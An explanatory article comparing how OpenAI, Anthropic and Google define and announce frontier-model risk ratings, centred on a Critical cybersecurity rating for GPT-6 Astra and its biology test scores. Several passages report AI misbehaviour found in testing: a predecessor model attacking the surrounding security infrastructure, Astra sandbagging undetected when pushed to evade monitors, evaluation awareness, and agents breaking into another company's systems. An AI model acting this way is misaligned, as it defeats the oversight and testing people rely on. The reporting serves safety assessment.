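# How AI developers communicate model risk classifications: system cards, executive statements and third-party evaluations

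## Risk ratings and the three ways companies announce them

Companies that build the most capable AI models rate how dangerous each one could be and publish the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a 3 September post on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A reader could conclude that OpenAI believes the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating alone does not show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could get Astra to do this, that Astra is inclined to attack anything by itself, or that anyone outside OpenAI agrees with the rating.

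Astra is a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most developers of such models have a *safety framework*, a published policy that defines levels of risk and the protections each level requires. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared these policies and counted twelve companies that had one. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

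Nine of the twelve policies contain *capability thresholds*. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a threshold is a concrete description of something an AI system might help a person do, or do on its own, that could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model can stay below every threshold and still do less severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet this standard, and now handles it under other policies.

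*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a model's capabilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor conversations, restrict some abilities to vetted users, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, which cause harm by acting in ways people didn't intend. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

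A *rating*, or risk classification, is the developer's conclusion about whether a model has reached a given level. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Test scores inform the rating but don't determine it, because the framework allows for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

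A rating can also be *precautionary*, meaning that the developer treats a model as having reached a level because it cannot show otherwise. Astra's rating was precautionary at first. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the threshold. Either statement could lead to a headline with the word "Critical" in it, although they make different claims.

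### Capability, propensity and residual risk

People often combine three questions when they ask how dangerous a model is: what it can do, what it tends to do (its propensity), and how much risk remains after safeguards. Astra is a good case for separating them because, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the answers changed in different directions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, includes a capability test in which models try to break into software of the kinds OpenAI uses internally. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, and Sol succeeded on one.

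Astra's propensity to misbehave, by contrast, was lower than Sol's. OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and deliberately included an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reported before the launch that, with production safeguards off, Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of prompts written to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

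Astra is better than Sol at breaking into computer systems but, in OpenAI's own tests, less likely to do so unasked and harder to persuade to do it. Someone could therefore cite accurate figures from the launch to call Astra either more dangerous or safer than Sol.

None of these figures measures residual risk, the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. The refusal rate comes closest, but it describes the model alone, without the monitors and account checks used in public deployment. OpenAI instead judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders can only partly check this judgement because the card's safeguards chapter summarises a fuller internal report. OpenAI withholds the rest because some of it could help attackers.

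A "Critical" rating therefore describes a model's capability but leaves the other two questions open. OpenAI's ratings used to work differently. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored risk both before and after mitigation and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. Since the 2025 revision, "High" has described what a model can do, and OpenAI may release a High model once it judges the safeguards good enough. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post explaining the change, describes separate reports on capability and safeguards, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to assess residual risk. A "high" from early 2024 and a "High" from 2026 may therefore measure different things.

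Other developers may again mix questions of capability, propensity and risk. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, companies are to define risk tiers by capability but may add propensities and risk estimates.

A model that sandbags, or holds back during tests, will look less capable than it is. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, but did not find it doing so of its own accord. Because sandbagging can only make a model look weaker, it gives little reason to doubt a Critical rating but more reason to doubt a finding that a model falls below a threshold, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra does not reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

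### System cards, announcements and outside tests

The public learns about risk ratings and the evidence for them from system cards, announcements and third-party evaluations. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Announcements include company blog posts and executives' written and spoken statements. A *third-party evaluation* is a test of the model by an organization other than its developer, whether or not the developer arranged it.

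| | System card | Announcement | Third-party evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | The developer | The developer or one of its executives | An outside company, nonprofit or government institute |
| **Main audience** | Researchers, officials, business customers | The general public, the press, customers | Developers, governments, researchers |
| **Timing** | Usually release day, sometimes weeks later | Any time, including well before release | Before release if the developer gives access, otherwise after |
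| **Evidence attached** | Scores, test methods, an account of safeguards | Selected results, often with a link to the card | The evaluator's own results, sometimes only in the developer's summary |
| **Means of correction** | Revised text, at best with a dated change log | A later post or statement | A revised report, or a revised card if the results appear only there |

Astra's card opens with a dated change log. The 22 September entry records that OpenAI had misconfigured a set of medical evaluations and was replacing Astra's scores. Keeping such a log is good practice and apparently uncommon. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and described version records for AI documentation as ad hoc or missing.

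Developers sometimes report the results of outside tests in their own system cards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, and Irregular, a security company, both tested Astra, and OpenAI's system card describes their findings in OpenAI's words.

Company blog posts fit better with executive statements than with system cards, even though the same company writes both posts and cards. In a post, as in an interview, the company chooses the timing and which results to share, and it has made no standing promise about what to include. It has made one about its formal disclosures. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each category it tracks and its reasons for deploying, plus a description of the safeguards if the model is beyond High. It is supposed to publish these in the system card. The August post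 on Astra came out 27 days before the card and gave a provisional rating but no test scores.

Still, the line between cards and posts is blurred. The post of 1 September contains much of what a card usually would, including the full definition of the threshold, benchmark results, and a warning that some of those results might be contaminated. The card begins like a press release ("Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra") because its first chapter is nearly identical to the launch-day post.

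The card and the post are nearly identical, but the card's paragraph on alignment has a sentence that the post lacks. It refers readers to a discussion of the tests' limitations, including *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour unrepresentative. OpenAI most likely added the sentence on 9 September, when it expanded that discussion in the card. If so, it made the correction in the card but not in the post, which is written for a wider audience.

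### How publication became an expectation

The practice began with the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every model they release, similar to the datasheets that come with electronic components. The card would list the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and how well it performs for different groups of people, by age, sex or skin type for instance. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-recognition systems already in use made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments.

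The template was not designed with catastrophic misuse in mind. It has a heading for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Developers still release a document along with the model, but it has grown so much that it barely resembles the original template. Astra's card, for example, has more than sixty figures.

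System cards widened the subject from the trained model to the product around it, including its filters, monitors and access rules. OpenAI published an early one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers still use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind, for example, still publishes "model cards", which summarise longer safety reports. The contents also vary. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section titles in the documents they reviewed, and found information on how to use a model under 97 different labels. Readers who want to compare two companies' ratings therefore have to find the matching passages first.

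In July 2023 several leading companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report on every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The promise applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose new model only matched a rival's best did not have to publish a report. Companies had to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly.

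The White House text did not require a rating. Frameworks that a few companies began publishing in September 2023 introduced thresholds, and the AI summit in Seoul made them a general expectation in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to assess whether a model had reached it, and to go ahead only if residual risk stayed below it. The commitments also covered models that match the most advanced ones, which the White House text had left out. Companies could still withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

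The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, which were to publish their frameworks by early 2025. Ten of the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list were among those sixteen.

Reports on individual models were also late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, describing it as its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a card for the model, a week after telling them one was "forthcoming". Critics called the delay a broken promise. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release.

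The White House text sets no deadline for the reports, so it is arguable whether a late report breaches its wording. Critics of late reports have the better case on the text's purpose. The stated reason for the reports was that people should understand the abilities and limits of the systems they use, and people lack that information when a report comes out weeks after they can start using a system.

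Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to set requirements companies could not avoid. By May 2026, OpenAI was publishing a separate document explaining how its practices fit two sets of requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026).

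## What the ratings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mean

OpenAI's scale has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI generally rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it brings a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" from the scale in 2025 because it did not use them in its decisions, so a model below High has no rating.

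Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses risks separately rather than on a single scale. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. In its system cards, Anthropic calls the weapons thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones, and it calls a set of safeguards ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It also rates *alignment risk*, the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against people's intentions, with a phrase such as "very low".

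Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a CCL as the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes Google has identified, if nobody took measures to prevent it. Google sets an *alert threshold* below each CCL. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment, so Google studies the model more closely and draws up a response plan. If the model turns out to be far from the CCL, Google may raise the alert threshold.

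Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which Google added on 17 April 2026, also lie below CCLs. A TCL marks an ability to cause harm that is "significant" but not "severe". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a Google post updated the same day, says TCLs are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. A model at a TCL has a dangerous capability that Google recognises, while a model that has only crossed an alert threshold may have none.

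### Cybersecurity and biology side by side

| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI High** | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats |
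| **OpenAI Critical** | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish, unaided |
| **Anthropic CB-1** | No threshold in the RSP | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
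| **Anthropic CB-2** | No threshold in the RSP | Stands in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon with catastrophic potential |
| **Google TCL** | No threshold | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| **Google CCL** | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

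OpenAI and Google both use "critical" in their cybersecurity ratings, but Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) looks closer to OpenAI's High. A model can reach Google's CCL by helping attackers enough to add severe harm, even if a person directs every step, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to work alone. A model at Google's CCL might therefore fall well short of OpenAI's Critical, and a headline about its "critical" hacking ability would mislead anyone who had just read about Astra.

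Google's definition also matches OpenAI's High rating only loosely. High depends on what a model can automate, which OpenAI can test fairly directly. Google has to estimate how much harm would follow, which depends on who would use the model and how well defenders would cope. OpenAI's definitions also leave room for judgement, because they give no number for "many" systems and no standard for "hardened" ones.

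Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability, but its RSP has no cyber threshold to compare the results with. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Even if Anthropic built a model as good at hacking as Astra, the RSP would have no equivalent of "Critical" for it to announce. Anthropic addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

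The biology definitions are easier to compare. OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google's CCL all concern help for people who are not leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 both cover new weapons, but Google has no separate level for them. Google's definitions also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI only studies as a "research category", partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

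OpenAI and Anthropic could rate the same model quite differently. Suppose that a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated pathogen with no human help. OpenAI would call this Critical. Anthropic would count it towards CB-1, because it reserves CB-2 for new weapons. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would otherwise have to recruit. The resulting weapon must also be capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2.

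The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For High, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. In principle, the 2023 baseline is the hardest to beat, because help that models already gave by then doesn't count. The choice probably matters less for the models of late 2026, which are far ahead of all three baselines.

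OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on complying with California and EU rules, uses a second scale that sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3. For cyber and biological risks, Tier 2 largely repeats the wording of High and Tier 3 that of Critical, so Astra should belong in Tier 3 for cybersecurity. But the tiers use a much broader definition of serious harm than the Preparedness Framework, one that includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. They also cover loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, although OpenAI describes most of that part as exploratory.

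### How much automated AI research counts

All three companies worry that AI could speed up its own development beyond what people can manage. OpenAI sets the lowest first threshold. It rates a model High for self-improvement if the model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a speed-up, sustained for several months, in which a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation.

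Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly include automated research, with further acceleration likely.

Anthropic's doubling means two years of progress in one. If developers use three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that pace gives a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold has not been reached if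 AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

Google has one CCL for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but Google gives no numerical threshold. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

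If AI tripled the pace of progress at each company, Anthropic would probably declare that its threshold had been reached, and Google would probably do the same for its acceleration level. OpenAI would not reach Critical on speed alone, because that level requires roughly a fivefold pace, but it could also reach Critical by building a superhuman research agent.

### What a company has to do after a rating

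At OpenAI, a High rating in biology requires strong safeguards against misuse before release, plus security controls to protect the model. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model itself before OpenAI uses it widely in-house, because a model able to get past OpenAI's technical restrictions could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

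At the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra came before the update. Eleven days after OpenAI gave Astra a precautionary rating on 7 August, the update was still only planned, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

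By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. The pause followed a hacking test in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. In that day's post, OpenAI also said that safeguards at this level must stop malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and must catch and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself.

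Whether this amounts to the promised halt is debatable. OpenAI could argue that the instruction applied only once it had rated Astra Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. But anyone who took the 2025 wording literally would have expected a fuller stop in August, because OpenAI already thought the model might be Critical.

Anthropic ties CB-1 to its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the classifiers, and extra security. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

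Under Anthropic's first RSP, in 2023, an "ASL" could refer to either a model or its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards, and it now uses the levels only for protections it already has in place. "An ASL-3 model" is therefore shorthand for a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic no longer defines a list of controls for each future level, so an "ASL-4" announcement to compare with OpenAI's "Critical" is unlikely.

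Since its February 2026 rewrite, the RSP has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the rewrite, favored being honest about such limits over retaining commitments that a company would not follow. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

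Before Google releases a model at a CCL for weapons or hacking, it has to judge that the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. It must support this judgement with a *safety case*, a detailed argument that the risks are under control. A TCL requires the risk assessment but no safety case. Google also recommends a level of security for each CCL but allows itself to use less, for example if other companies' security for similar models is no better.

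OpenAI has a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. So at both companies, the safeguards behind a given rating can depend on what competitors have done.

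### "Very low" and "low" alignment risk

Anthropic's alignment risk rating refers to residual risk. Anthropic considers what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the company monitors it, then judges how likely the model is to commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more probable.

Google's closest counterpart is its TCL for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it is good enough at understanding its own circumstances and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then starts to assess the remaining risk periodically, whereas Anthropic uses its phrase to report the result of an assessment.

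Two models can have the same rating but differ in risk. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It is also easy to misstate a rating. The summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, at first gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on 25 June 2026 to match the body of the card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did raise its general estimate to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These incidents changed the rating even though the RSP has no cyber threshold.

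The same model could receive both a "Critical" rating from OpenAI and a "low" rating from Anthropic, which can sound like opposite verdicts, if it were extremely good at hacking, had little inclination to hack unasked, and worked under close monitoring.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro on OpenAI's scale

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, two months before version 3.1 of its framework. The matching version numbers are a coincidence. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level (CCL). OpenAI's scale has no equivalent intermediate status, so it is unclear how OpenAI would have rated the model.

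Gemini would almost certainly not be rated Critical on OpenAI's scale. A model that could break into many hardened systems on its own would surely help attackers enough to reach Google's critical capability level (CCL) for cyberattacks, and Google found that Gemini did not reach that level.

A High rating from OpenAI is harder to rule out. If High and Google's CCL are roughly comparable, Gemini fell short of both. But OpenAI sometimes gives precautionary ratings, and it might have given Gemini one because Google's alert indicates that the model may be near the CCL. February 2026 was also when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

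The alert alone is weak evidence for that. The November 2025 edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety testing by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes an earlier Google model that had already crossed an alert threshold for cyber capability. At that point OpenAI had not yet released a model that it treated as High. Google's models may have been ahead in hacking, but it is more likely that Google sets its alert threshold low to get early warning.

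Based on Google's rating alone, OpenAI could have rated Gemini 3.1 Pro High as a precaution or given it no grade. On OpenAI's newer scale, the model would have been in Tier 2 or Tier 1. To decide, OpenAI would have needed to know whether Gemini could automate an attack from start to finish, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. The answer would have mattered in practice, because a High rating requires strong safeguards before release, while crossing Google's alert threshold requires a closer look and a response plan.

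### Developers without comparable ratings

Other large developers have published less that fits the table above. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divides the risks it considers into malicious use and loss of control, and describes the company's approach as evaluating model behaviour and adding safeguards. Behaviour is closer to propensity than to capability, so a good result on such tests would not place Grok above or below OpenAI's High. OpenAI drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework when choosing criteria for which capabilities to track.

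The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed no biological or chemical tests for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, against ten or more for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The blank entry means only that the institute found no such tests, so R1 could have been above or below any of the thresholds discussed earlier. DeepSeek has released newer models since and may test them differently.

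## How a system card turns test scores into a rating

To rate a model High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI has to judge whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Nobody can test that directly without doing something dangerous, so OpenAI tests related skills and reasons from the scores. It starts with a threat model, picks tests to match, tries to get the model's best performance, and compares the scores with thresholds. It then applies expert judgement, reviews the findings internally and publishes a verdict. GPT-6 Astra is a good example because OpenAI rated it High in this category and Critical in cybersecurity, and its system card shows most of these steps.

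### From a threat model to four tests

A *threat model* is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what currently stops them. In Astra's card, OpenAI hypothesises that one of a novice's main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through lab work and rarely write down. It also expects that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single useful answer than about sustained help.

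If troubleshooting is the obstacle, skill at troubleshooting is a reasonable *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the danger itself. OpenAI uses four proxy tests for the High level:

- **Virology troubleshooting** has 322 questions from SecureBio. The model must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones.
- **ProtocolQA** has 108 open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory procedures.
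- **Tacit knowledge** has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has never published.
- **TroubleshootingBench** has 156 questions about procedures that scientists have used in their own labs and that are not available online.

All four are biology tests. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe, and it uses the biology results to rate the whole category. A High rating "in biology and chemistry" therefore provides very little information about what Astra can do in chemistry.

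OpenAI also draws on red-teaming (experts trying to get dangerous help out of the model), outside tests, and earlier *uplift studies*, in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI help. Uplift studies come closest to testing whether a model meets the definition of High. OpenAI writes that further studies of this kind might still change its conclusion about Astra.

### Adjusting for refusals

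OpenAI tried various prompts and kinds of *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It also trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, and on a test a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore reports a raw score, which counts refusals as failures, and a refusal-adjusted score, which counts them as successes.

| Test | Raw score (%) | Refusal-adjusted score (%) | Threshold (%) | Above the threshold? |
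|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology troubleshooting** | 55.78 | 63.11 | 31 | Yes, on both scores |
| **ProtocolQA** | 41.36 | 45.37 | 54 | No |
| **Tacit knowledge** | 63.33 | 90.00 | 80 | Only after adjustment |
| **TroubleshootingBench** | 48.44 | 63.46 | 36.4 | Yes, on both scores |

Astra passes two of the four tests on raw scores and three after adjustment, with the tacit knowledge test accounting for the difference. Its raw and adjusted scores on that test correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, which implies that Astra refused about 16 questions. OpenAI calls the adjusted score an upper bound because it assumes Astra would have got all 16 right. Astra needed only 10 of them to reach the threshold, and it got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right. Unless the refused questions were much harder, it probably would have passed if it had answered them.

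SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, on the tacit knowledge test and roughly 60%, 43% and 57% on the other three. Astra would still exceed the thresholds on the same three of the four tests.

OpenAI's method affects comparisons between models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused noticeably more than its predecessors on some tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in those scores mostly to safety training. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, OpenAI reported 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Astra's raw score is almost the same, but its adjusted score is 15 points higher, and someone who compared that with Sol's figure could easily conclude that Astra was much better at biology. OpenAI's own charts have made this kind of mistake easy. In Sol's system card, OpenAI had to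 explain that an older model, GPT-5.4, looked weak on the tacit knowledge test only because the chart showed its unadjusted score of 65% instead of its adjusted score of 83.8%.

A cleaner solution is to test a *helpful-only* model, which, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains, has no outer guardrails and no learned habit of refusing. OpenAI did this for the biology tests in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its users. It also used a helpful-only version of Astra on tests for the Critical level. For the High level, a generous estimate of a model's ability is fairly harmless, since at worst the model gets protections it didn't need.

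### What the thresholds compare

OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", meaning that they inform the rating but don't automatically determine it. On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert performance, the score that only a fifth of experts beat. The expert samples are small, with 36 virologists for the virology test, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score.

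OpenAI set the tacit knowledge threshold differently, by taking the most common expert answer to each question and scoring the experts as a group. This is a harder standard than the score of a single good expert. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert on this test at 63%. By that standard, Astra's raw score of 63.33% would have narrowly passed, and its scores on three of the four tests would have been above their thresholds before any adjustment for refusals.

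The label for the same score has also changed. In 2025, 54% on ProtocolQA was labeled the experts' consensus score, but Astra's card labels it the 80th percentile. Both labels could be accurate, but they give readers different ideas of how good 54% is.

A bigger problem is that the thresholds compare the model with experts, while the definition of High is about helping novices. A model that troubleshoots better than most experts can plausibly supply much of what a novice lacks, but the novice still has to ask the right questions, notice bad advice and do the work by hand. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model gave wrong details that could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

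Turning the scores into a rating takes judgement. Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should be treated as High. OpenAI gives no rule for how many passes are enough. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership then review the case, as they do for every rating. The public sees the outcome but not any disagreement that preceded it.

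OpenAI states Astra's rating more firmly in one part of the card than in another. At the start of the chapter on severe risks, it writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed section it writes only that it is "treating" Astra as High. A journalist could therefore accurately report the rating as a finding or as a precaution, depending on which passage they quoted.

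### "Treat as High"

OpenAI first used the precautionary wording on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent and decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. No OpenAI product had received that rating before. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High.

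The scores alone did not require the decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. On ProtocolQA, it scored highest of the models tested but still below the median expert's 42%. On tacit knowledge, like the other models, it scored above the 80th-percentile expert but below the experts' consensus score.

OpenAI's reason was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High. It argued that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if no single one looked important. A company that only asked whether each model was much more dangerous than the last could answer "no" every time and still end up far past the threshold.

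So "treat as High" is a decision about safeguards. The model gets the protections that a High model needs, even though it's still unclear whether it could really help a novice. The argument for this approach is that missing a dangerous model could help someone make a weapon, which is much worse than some biologists running into refusals they shouldn't have because a harmless model was rated High. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

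Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices, a claim OpenAI had declined to make.

A precautionary rating is also less informative than a firm one. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5's reasoning model, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and was still using it for Astra fourteen months after the agent's launch. By then the evidence was much stronger, with a virology score well above the threshold, but the rating and the caveat hadn't changed. OpenAI may be unable to drop the caveat without better uplift studies. It also has less reason to hurry, since the model already has High safeguards and only a move to the next level would change anything. In cybersecurity, where the next level was at stake, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out Critical to a firm finding in less than a month.

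### Why OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical

A Critical rating in biology and chemistry means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI expects the obstacles to creating such a threat to include coming up with the idea and designing a new pathogen. It now has four tests of biological design, after retiring two of its original three and adding three more. In each, the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already done.

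| Test | Measure | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAV packaging** | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| **SHP2 protein function** | R² (1 is a perfect prediction) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry** | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| **Phage–plasmid co-evolution** | Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Most of the gaps are too big to be noise. On the SHP2 test, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, so two versions of the same model can evidently differ by 0.05. Astra fell short of the thresholds by much more than that, 0.20 on SHP2 and 0.30 on cell entry. Its AAV score was closer to its threshold but barely different from Sol's 0.529.

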